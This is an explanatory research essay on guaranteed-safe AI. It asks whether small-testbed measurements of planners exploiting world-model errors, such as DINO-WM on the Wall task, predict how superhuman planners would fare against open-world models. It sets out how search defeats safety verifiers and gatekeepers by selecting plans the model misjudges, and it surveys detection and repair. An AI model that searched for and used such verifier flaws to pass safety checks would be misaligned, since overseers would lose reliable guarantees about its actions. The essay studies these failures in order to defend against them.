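# Whether small-testbed trends in world-model exploitation predict superhuman planners in open-world models

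## Planners, world models and safety proofs

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a mathematical safety guarantee before it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Developers would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, state in the same terms which outcomes are acceptable, and then prove that the system's actions lead to acceptable outcomes with high enough probability. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the description is accurate, and a system that searches hard for good plans may find exactly the plans for which the description is wrong.

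Researchers can watch this happen in small simulated environments and measure whether it gets worse as the search gets stronger. They would like to know how a system that plans far better than any person would fare against a mathematical model of the open world, but that is harder to find out.

### One robot, two rooms and a door

A world model is a description, learned or written, that predicts what follows from each action. A planner is any procedure that searches for actions whose predicted outcome scores well. For example, a robot in a two-room building has to reach a spot in the other room, through the one door in the wall between them. Its world model takes a picture of the rooms and a proposed movement and predicts what the rooms will look like afterwards. Its planner generates sequences of movements, runs each one through the world model and keeps the sequence whose predicted end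 is nearest the target.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built almost exactly this, with a simulated agent in place of the robot. For their "Wall" environment, they recorded 1,920 random walks of 50 steps each and trained a neural network on them as the world model. An existing image-recognition network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, the latent state. The world model predicts the next latent state, rather than pixels, from the current one and the action.

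Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

1. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The world model predicts the final latent state of each sequence, ẑ_T.
3. Each sequence gets a cost, C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between that prediction and the latent state z_g of a picture of the goal.
4. The planner keeps the few cheapest sequences, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again.

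After a fixed number of rounds the agent carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans afresh.

The real wall plays no part in this procedure. If the world model wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of movements takes the agent straight through the wall, that sequence gets an excellent score. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a planner that chose such plans, which reached the goal in the model but ended on the wrong side of the wall in the simulator. This is called model exploitation, which means choosing a plan because the world model misjudges it, so that the plan scores well in the model but badly in reality. A prediction error does no such harm if it concerns movements that no planner would pick, or if it makes a good plan look bad while other good plans remain.

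The planner needs no intent to deceive, and the consequences can be worse than a missed target. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its view. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

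Wall is a testbed, meaning a small simulated environment in which an experimenter can check the true outcome of every plan. Its simulator determines what happens, so it is correct by definition. The planner instead relies on a learned world model, which approximates the simulator and can be wrong. Outside a testbed, the real world determines what happens, and no simulator is correct by definition. An open-world model is a model of a setting whose relevant variables nobody can list in advance. In a real house, for example, the door may stick, someone may have mopped the floor, or a child may be sitting on the far side of the door.

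Planner strength means how highly the world model scores the best plan the search can find. A planner can get stronger by trying more candidate plans or by using a better search method. A superhuman planner finds plans that no human expert would find or foresee.

### What a guarantee consists of

The case for proofs starts from the weakness of tests. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any does not show that there is none. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want a quantitative argument that a system is safe, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

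The **world model** comes in a general form. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for the actions and O for what the system can observe. The world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because there are two kinds of uncertainty to cover. The robot's wheels may slip on 2% of turns, and a single distribution can express that. Whether a resident will leave a chair in the doorway is another matter: if nobody can put a figure on it, the model can include both cases and leave the odds open. The literature calls the first kind Bayesian uncertainty and the second Knightian.

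The **safety specification** assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions. For the robot, the number might be the probability that it crosses the room without hitting anyone. The **verifier** computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, say above 0.9999. The verifier's output may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right value with more computation.

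Dalrymple and colleagues also say what the specification and world model should contain. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should overapproximate them conservatively, which means predicting a range of outcomes wide enough to contain the true one.

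The word "relevant" in that condition means developers don't have to model everything. Proving that the robot never leaves the building takes a far less detailed model than proving that it never harms anyone. But choosing which effects are relevant involves a claim about the world, and no proof inside the model can establish that claim.

The same authors calculate how model error weakens a safety guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. The bound is valid only if ε holds for the steps the system actually takes. An error rate measured on ordinary movements does not provide such an ε for movements that a planner found by search, because those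 may be the ones on which the model errs.

In the Wall experiment the planner searches the world model directly, whereas in guaranteed-safe AI the verifier uses the world model and any kind of system can propose the actions. This separation does not remove the optimization pressure on the world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only with a checked proof of safety. The design includes a training loop that adapts a powerful AI model until the prover can verify it. Such a loop in effect searches for policies that pass the check, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the world model may pass.

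The specification can fail too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, warns that a foolproof list of unacceptable behaviours could be exponentially long, so any specification will be imperfect. This is a problem for formal certification. The paper proposes blocking an action if any plausible reading of the specification gives too high a probability of violation. Model exploitation would remain a problem even with a perfect specification, because the verifier would be applying it to the wrong predictions.

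### Levels of world model

World models differ greatly in how thoroughly people can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if developers got it to work.

| Level | What describes the world | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No world model; assumptions sit implicitly in the training data and the system's design | – |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The neural network that predicts the two rooms in Wall |
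| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they already trust | Scientist AI |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The gatekeeper's mathematical models |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Physics-based models for provably safe hardware |
| 5 | No world model; the specification must hold in every possible world | – |

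At Level 1, an experimenter can compare the network's predictions with outcomes but cannot directly see why it makes them. In the Scientist AI approach, at Level 2, a neural network approximates a probability distribution over theories given the data, so a tester can check whether it gives enough weight to particular theories from the scientific literature. For Dalrymple's gatekeeper, at Level 3, AI models propose pieces of a mathematical model, and people review every change in a version-control system. Dalrymple's thesis requires these audits because the safety proof relies on the model as ground truth about what might happen.

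At Level 4, a sound abstraction is a coarser description that leaves out nothing the underlying physics allows. Even a sound abstraction has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

The way a world model is built does not determine its level. A language model can write one as a probabilistic program, which might be Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Engineers have also built models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, where they know or control the surroundings, and the paper rates that approach Level 4 or 5. One system can also combine levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it. A planner that exploits model errors would then need to find them only in the weakest part.

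Most experiments on model exploitation test Level 1, where trained models are available to download and run, but the proposals rely on the higher levels. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) writes that current models predict well but often omit the operating assumptions, causal links and safety limits that a safety argument depends on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research goals and calls them challenging to construct.

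ARIA is paying for some of that construction. According to its *Funded projects*, ARIA's theory teams are working towards formal models that soundly overapproximate a wide range of applications. But the programme has narrowed its near-term aims. Ammann explains in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, moved its £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification, and now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme, which ends in 2027, would also like to model robots among people, epidemics and the climate. For settings this open, the audited models that the proposals call for are still largely a research goal, so experimenters have little to run a strong planner against.

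### From the testbed to the world

That leaves an inference from what people can measure. It runs as follows:

1. Experimenters train a world model in a testbed, let a planner search it, and count how often the chosen plan succeeds in the model and fails in the simulator.
2. They repeat this with weaker and stronger planners and fit a trend of exploitation against planner strength.
3. They carry the trend to a stronger planner, a larger state space and a world whose variables nobody has fully listed.

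The last step contains three separate extrapolations.

The most familiar extrapolation is to a stronger planner. When Zhou and colleagues timed their planner, it scored 100 candidate plans in each of 10 rounds. An experimenter can raise those numbers a thousandfold and see whether the trend continues. But a superhuman planner might search in a different way, and two planners that find equally high-scoring plans might exploit the model at different rates.

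A larger state space changes the model as well as the search. State dimension is the number of independent values needed to describe a state, and the agent's position in Wall takes two. (The latent state has 75,264 numbers per picture, but most of them describe the picture, not what the agent can change.) A furnished house with people in it has a far higher state dimension, and 1,920 random walks would cover very little of its state space. Even if the trend from the two rooms holds there for planners of any strength, it could be wrong for the house.

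The move to an open world is different again, because increasing any quantity in the testbed doesn't produce one. Whoever wrote the simulator has already listed every variable that affects the outcome. An experimenter can leave one out of the world model to imitate ignorance, but still chooses which one to leave out.

Evidence for one of these extrapolations is not evidence for the others. If each had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all three hold would be about 51%.

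Critics of guaranteed-safe AI would want to conclude that exploitation keeps rising as planners get stronger, so that the proofs fail for the systems that most need them. Proponents would want to conclude that exploitation levels off, or that a careful enough world model keeps it low, so that a guarantee is still meaningful when the planner is superhuman.

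## How search selects plans that the model gets wrong

A world model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the plan a planner picks. Choosing the highest-scoring plan favours both good plans and plans that the model overrates. A few formulas show how strong the second effect is and when it outweighs the first.

### The winner's error

Suppose the robot has N plans for reaching the other room, all equally good in reality. Its world model scores each plan with a random error, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan with the largest error in its favour.

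Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it needs no bias in the individual estimates. Write v for an option's true value and ṽ for its estimate. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

ṽ(i*) − v(i*) ≥ ṽ(i*) − v(i′) ≥ ṽ(i′) − v(i′).

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than i′, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The last expression is the error on i′. Since the choice of i′ does not depend on the estimates, this error averages zero, so the error on i* averages zero or more. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average overestimate of i* is 0.56s for 2 options, 0.85s for 3 and 1.54s for 10.

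For larger numbers there is a simple bound. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states that the largest of N Gaussian errors averages at most

s √(2 ln N).

The derivation starts with any positive number t. e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all N plans, and each term in that sum averages e^(t²s²/2). Because the exponential curves upwards, e^(t × average largest error) is then at most N e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound of (ln N)/t + ts²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s.

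The bound is 4.3s for 9,000 plans, 5.3s for a million and 7.4s for a trillion. It is slightly loose, since a sharper formula in the same notes gives a typical largest error of about 4.8s among a million plans. Either way, comparing a million times as many plans raises the largest error by only about two standard deviations.

Here N is the number of plans drawn at random. A planner that improves its candidates as it searches can reach the same score with far fewer evaluations, so for such a planner N is better read as the number of random plans needed to match its result. In that sense, an N of a trillion is not unreasonably large.

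Errors that plans share affect the choice of plan less. If the model overestimates the speed of the robot's wheels, it may overrate every plan by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The expected disappointment is also smaller when the plans' true values are further apart. *The Optimizer's Curse*, the paper that named the effect, reported this pattern, and a later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the numbers for this case but kept the pattern.

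Disappointment can also occur without loss. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the gap between a winner's measured and true results from whether the best treatment won. When a planner chooses among N equally good plans, it overrates its choice but loses nothing by it. A safety guarantee is still weakened, because the verified number is too high.

### Why the tail matters

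The slow growth above depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how rare large errors are. Gaussian errors have a light tail, so an error of 10s is almost impossible. Under a power law, large errors are still rare but much more likely than under a Gaussian. *Heavy tails, extreme value statistics* (Grosskinsky and Southall, 2019) defines a power-law tail of index α as one where the chance of exceeding x shrinks like x^(−α).

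If the index is 2, the chance of an error above x is (c/x)² for some scale c. The largest of N errors will be roughly the size that one plan in N exceeds. Setting N(c/x)² = 1 gives x = c√N. A simulation on R-bloggers (2012) illustrates this scaling by dividing the maximum of each 100-draw sample by √100, which gives the predicted limiting distribution.

| Plans compared | Largest error, Gaussian (upper bound) | Largest error, power law of index 2 (typical size) |
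|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 4.3s | 95c |
| 1 million | 5.3s | 1,000c |
| 1 trillion | 7.4s | 1,000,000c |

(The second scale is c because a power law of index 2 has no finite standard deviation.) With Gaussian errors, a superhuman planner would find errors less than twice as large as those found by a planner that tries 9,000 plans. With power-law errors, it could find errors ten thousand times as large. A testbed trend measured only up to 9,000 plans can therefore be harmless or alarming, depending on the tail of the error distribution, which few of those plans reach.

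Errors can also be bounded. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier often outputs a probability, which can be wrong by at most 1. Exploitation then depends mainly on how many plans the model misjudges completely. If one random plan in 100,000 is misjudged this badly, a search of 9,000 plans has about a 9% chance of including one, and a search of a million is almost certain to. As the search grows, exploitation would look negligible at first, then rise steeply and level off.

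### When harder search still helps

Real plans differ in quality, so harder search should find better plans as well as larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out which effect dominates. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of a human judge, but their mathematics applies to any score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

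Suppose that V and X are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviations v and s. A plan that scores u then has an expected true value of

u × v² / (v² + s²).

The fraction does not change with u. If v = s, half of any gain in score is a gain in true value. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an expected true value of about 1.1v, and the best-scoring of a million about 3.4v. The expected error of the best-scoring plan grows just as fast, so the model overestimates the chosen plan by more even as the plan improves.

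This happens because a very high Gaussian score is most likely to come from a moderately large true value plus a moderately large error. With v = s = 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6.

Heavy-tailed errors reverse this. With power-law errors of index 2 and c = 1, one plan in 10,000 has an error above 100, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a Gaussian true value above 10, so almost every plan with an enormous score is an ordinary plan with an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove what happens in both cases as the minimum score for selecting a plan rises. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail is light enough, the expected true value of the selected plans rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. If the tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier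 than that of true value, the expected true value falls back to the average for all plans before selection.

They also simulated picking the best-scoring of N samples, with N from 1 to 65,536. When the scoring errors were normally distributed, the true value of the chosen sample rose steadily with N. They then tried three heavier-tailed error distributions (the lognormal and two versions of Student's t), each with two distributions of true value. In five of these six cases, true value peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked much later. An experimenter who stopped at 100 samples would have seen mostly improvement in all six cases and might have recommended more search, without knowing that the trend would reverse.

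Small testbeds have shown success falling as search gets longer. This rules out independent Gaussian values and errors, because true value could then only rise. Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, but so could light-tailed errors that depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which true value is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The score is exact for plans whose true value is above 1 or below −1, and has Gaussian errors of standard deviation 2 for the plans in between. The errors average zero at every true value. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected plans still falls to zero, because the highest scores go to mediocre plans with large errors.

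A learned world model could easily behave like this. It might predict the direct route through the door very well, because it has seen many such movements, but make very inaccurate predictions about unusual movements along the wall that lead nowhere. In a testbed, an experimenter can distinguish this from heavy tails because they have the true value and the error of every sampled plan.

Measuring the tail is harder. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found the shape of the tail ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores looked light-tailed. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they then searched directly for high-scoring strings, but found only modest scores. They still could not rule out a heavier tail, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. World models pose the same difficulty,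 because the errors that a superhuman planner would find are rarer than any in the sample.

### An error rate for the chosen plan

The same selection effect limits the guarantees that a verifier can provide. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ, but ε must be the per-step error rate for the plan that the system carries out. The average error rate over many test plans can be far lower.

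Suppose every plan has 100 steps. The model is right at every step of 9,999 plans in 10,000, and wrong at every step of the remaining one. Its average error rate is 0.0001 per step, so the formula appears to give a 99% probability of safety. If a planner compares a million plans, the model gets about 100 of them wrong. If the errors give one of these the top score, the planner selects it. For that plan ε is 1, so the formula gives no guarantee of safety.

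ε therefore has to be the probability of error given that the planner chose this plan. It depends on the planner as well as the model, so a developer who installs a stronger planner has to estimate it again.

An older result makes the same point for planning in general. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner that picks the best policy from some set according to an inaccurate model. They prove that its loss, compared with the best policy of all, is at most

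(loss from considering only this set) + 2 × (largest error in value over the set).

Adding policies to the set can only shrink the first term and increase the second. In random environments with ten states, the planner did best when it considered moderately random policies, which are harder to tailor to the model's mistakes. The best amount of randomness fell as the model got more data.

Their paper also bounds the largest error when the model is built by counting outcomes over n trials of every action in every state. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, as in the Gaussian case, and shrinks with √n. Light tails are a reasonable expectation here because the only errors come from limited data about a complete list of states. The argument doesn't cover a model that omits a variable, because more trials don't average out that kind of error.

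### Reversed rankings

All of this treats errors as random draws. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, makes no such assumption and asks whether an inaccurate model can avoid exploitation at all. It defines exploitation through rankings. Let T be the true rule for how actions change the state and T′ the model's version. Let J_T(π) be the total reward to expect from policy π under T, with later rewards counting for less. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

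J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

That is, reality favours one policy and the model favours the other. The definition does not require any planner to choose the wrong one.

The main theorem is that such a reversal exists in every policy set that contains an open subset, unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of the two. A policy here can mix actions, for instance by turning left with probability 0.3. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

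The proof uses the direction in which a small change of policy raises value fastest. If this direction differs between reality and the model, some small change improves the policy in one and worsens it in the other, so taking a small step each way along that change gives a reversed pair. Reversed pairs can be avoided only if the two directions agree throughout the open subset, and the paper shows that the rankings must then agree on all policies. Restricting the choice to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because both sets still contain open subsets.

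This can happen even in a very small model. The paper uses an environment with three states, two actions and a discount of 0.9, so a reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier. Only the first state gives a reward. Action A tends to lead to that state, and action B tends to lead away from it. Blending the true probabilities with 30% pure chance produces an inaccurate model. This model still correctly ranks all policies that use A with the same probability in every state. Always choosing A is worth about 5.7 in reality and 4.8 in the model, while never choosing A is worth about 1.2 in reality and 1.9 in the model.

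Once a policy can use a different probability in each state, there are three numbers to adjust instead of one, and reversals appear. Solving the equations for two such policies gives these values:

| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the blended model |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% of the time in the first state, B otherwise | 2.40 | 2.82 |
| A in the third state, B otherwise | 2.51 | 2.69 |

Although the pair is exploitable, a planner that can choose freely would still find the best policy, because always choosing A is best both in reality and in the blended model. The theorem proves that the model ranks some policies wrongly, but not that a planner will end up with a bad plan.

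The paper acknowledges that its definition counts even tiny reversals, and that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety. The results also cover only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas even the agent in Wall moves through continuous space. For finite sets of policies, nobody has a general rule for when reversals must occur. In one two-state example with three policies, every possible model gives the same ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of 9,000 plans, although the planner's model may well be exploitable.

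### How far ahead a model can be trusted

To set aside the trivial cases, the paper introduces a tolerance τ and counts a reversal only if both value differences exceed it. This makes a positive guarantee possible. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter: 10 for a discount of 0.9, and 100 for 0.99. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, defined as the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any event after any action in any state. No reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

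H = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2.

With effective horizon h, the model's error in estimating any one policy's value has a known limit of h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). A reversal larger than τ in both directions requires errors on the two policies that total more than 2τ, so at least one error must exceed τ. Setting the limit equal to τ and solving for h gives the formula.

With a tolerance of 1, the most reward a single step can give, the formula for the effective horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the worst-case error. An error of 0.1 allows an effective horizon of about 4, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33. A horizon of 100 requires an error of about 0.0001, and a horizon of 1,000 requires about 0.000001, so planning ten times as far ahead requires an error roughly a hundred times smaller.

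Some models reach this bound, so no tighter one can be derived from δ alone. For a particular model, though, the bound can be far too loose. In two other inaccurate models of the three-state environment, it allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest reversals among policies that use A equally often in every state are 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the larger worst-case error has the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to how exploitable a model is.

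The formula does have one major advantage, which is that it has no term for the planner. It holds for every set of policies, so it would hold for a superhuman planner as well as for a random search. Anyone who knew δ would not need to extrapolate from weak planners to strong ones.

But δ is a maximum over all combinations of state and action. The three-state environment has six combinations, and an experimenter can compare the model with the truth in each. A larger testbed takes more computation to check, but the simulator still supplies every true answer. In an open world, nobody can list all the states, so nobody can check them all. A tester who observes 96,000 random steps without a wrong prediction can conclude that errors are rare on steps of that kind, but the test doesn't limit how large an error could be on other steps. If the model is perfect except for one spot where it wrongly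 predicts that the robot will pass through the wall, δ is 1, and the guaranteed horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps.

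## What small testbeds have measured

A world model can pass a test on recorded movements and still fail on movements that a planner finds. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a simulated task in which an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The world model predicted collisions between the ball and cup correctly for ordinary action sequences, but a planner searching the model found sequences for which it predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup.

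One study compared planning in learned models of five simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, with planning in the true simulator. The planner was weak. For each decision, it drew a single batch of 200 to 500 action sequences and used the best one. Even so, it often overestimated its reward when planning in the learned models, but rarely when planning in the true simulator. For the humanoid, it overestimated reward at almost every time step and planned movements that left the humanoid floating in mid-air.

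The humanoid model made obviously wrong predictions even when no planner was searching it, so its failures may reflect a bad model as much as exploitation. That makes them weak evidence that exploitation grows with state dimension. Lutter and colleagues also found problems in the ball and cup, a far simpler system, and attributed them to a local feature, the abrupt change of motion at contact. They did not vary the planner's strength, so their results don't show how exploitation changes as planners get stronger.

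### One search, thirty plans

Tian and colleagues measured a trend within a single search. They used three similar published families of world models, DINO-WM (which includes the Wall model), LeWM and JEPA-WM. Their main planner was again the cross-entropy method. On Wall, a plan is 25 two-dimensional movements, or 50 numbers. In each of 30 rounds, the planner drew 300 plans, kept the 30 with the best scores and centred the next draw on their average. Its final plan was the average after the last round.

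One search therefore scores 9,000 plans. Benchmarks usually report only how an episode ends, but for each of 148 pairs of start and goal, Tian and colleagues executed the current plan from the same starting position after every round.

Success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and to 28% when the search was extended to 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, so after round 11 the planner was finding plans that scored better under the model but succeeded less often. The pattern was much weaker with LeWM. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another pair of rooms with a door.

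To see what the planner was selecting for, they also executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20 only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference was model error, which is the selection effect the formulas describe.

The effect of extra computation depends on how the planner spends it. On Wall, doubling the rounds lowered success from 39% to 28%, while tripling the candidates in each round gave 45%, a gain too small to rule out chance. On Cube, success was lower with triple the candidates, at 59% compared with 64%. The number of plans scored is therefore a poor measure of planner strength for this purpose.

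### Thirteen combinations

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues defined an adversarial rate as the fraction of problems solved after at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52%. The rate can be much higher than the fall in success because the planner solves some problems late while losing others. The number of problems solved fell by only about 25 between the best round and the last. Executing 30 plans per problem also gives the planner 30 chances to succeed by luck, which can inflate the rate a little.

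The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, also draws random variations of a plan, but it averages all of them, giving much more weight to those that score best, instead of keeping the best 30. The extra tasks were PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into position), Reacher (moving a two-link arm to a target pose) and PointMaze (steering a point through a maze).

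| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost by the end, out of those solved at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
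| Wall | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The size of the task does not explain this order. Wall and PointMaze are both navigation in a plane, yet DINO-WM with the same planner scores 52% on Wall and 0% on PointMaze. With 50 problems, a true rate of up to about 6% could produce that zero, but the gap would still be large. TwoRoom is almost the same task as Wall and scores 7%. A plan for Cube has 125 numbers, more than twice as many as a plan for Wall, and Cube scores 16%.

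Tian and colleagues traced the Wall result to a mistake in the published training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. When it predicted positions, it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

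Retraining on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the same retraining reached 84% success with corrected positions but only 42% with the original ones, so the extra training does not explain the improvement. One defect in the data therefore accounts for nearly all of the exploitation that the cross-entropy method showed on Wall. A trend fitted through Wall and PointMaze without accounting for this defect would mostly reflect which dataset contained it.

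Measuring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the exploitation. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues cut the published model's validation error from 0.066 to 0.012 by re-estimating some of its internal statistics, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced defects by rounding the numbers inside the world model's predictor more and more coarsely, while keeping PushT, its problems and the planner fixed. It counted a scoring failure when the planner failed and the model rated one of the plans the planner had tried at least as highly as a solution known to work. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 6% of all problems at full precision to 38% at 6 bits per number, 91% at 4 bits and 100% at 3 bits. With JEPA-WM, the figures at the same precisions were 6%, 0%, 25% and 100%. The rate of exploitation therefore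 varied across almost its whole range while the dimensions of state and plan stayed the same.

### Detection and repair

If plans that exploit the world model looked unusual, a developer could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for distinguishing failing plans from successful ones. They rated each score by the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

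| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the size of the planned actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The planner has already optimized the predicted ending to look like the goal, so the ending is little help in detecting exploitation. On Wall, all but one of the exploited plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image is. Restricting actions to the range seen in training lowered the rate to 37% on Wall but didn't help on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

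What worked better was a round-trip check. A small second network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the movement between them. If the plan called for a different movement, the prediction and the plan disagree. The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r,

where r is the average squared disagreement, σ_c and σ_r are the spreads of cost and disagreement among the current candidates, and β sets the weight of the check. The world models predict one state for every five movements, and many sets of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum.

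On Wall, the check raised success from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate to 10% without correcting the data. It also raised success from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall. Across fourteen settings, the gain was larger where the adversarial rate had been higher. Where that rate had been low, the check brought no significant gain, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%.

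The most interesting result for extrapolation is that success on Wall with the check dropped from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. Success held steady on Cube and TwoRoom. With the check, the planner optimizes the combined score, and on Wall a longer search seems to find errors in that score too. A check that works against one planner may therefore need retesting against a stronger one.

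Replanning hides much of the problem. Under the published Wall protocol, each search stops after 10 rounds and the agent replans from wherever it ends up. By its second plan, it has solved 88% of the problems even without the check. The agent here is a simulated dot, and this result is less reassuring for settings where the first bad plan does the damage.

Developers can also repair the world model itself. Sommer and Schilling (2026) did this in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, after building a different kind of planner called RP1. RP1 starts from a plan of zeros. The world model predicts the plan's outcome, a second network estimates how many steps remain to the goal, and a third network, trained entirely on imagined outcomes, uses that estimate and its slope to revise the plan. RP1 finishes after eight revisions and nine predictions.

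On Cube with LeWM, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time. The cross-entropy method with 9,000 predictions succeeded 74% of the time, or 80% when it used RP1's estimate of remaining steps. An arm that does nothing scores 56%, because many cubes start close enough to their target to count as successes. In some of RP1's failures, Sommer and Schilling found that the gripper missed the cube but the model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm.

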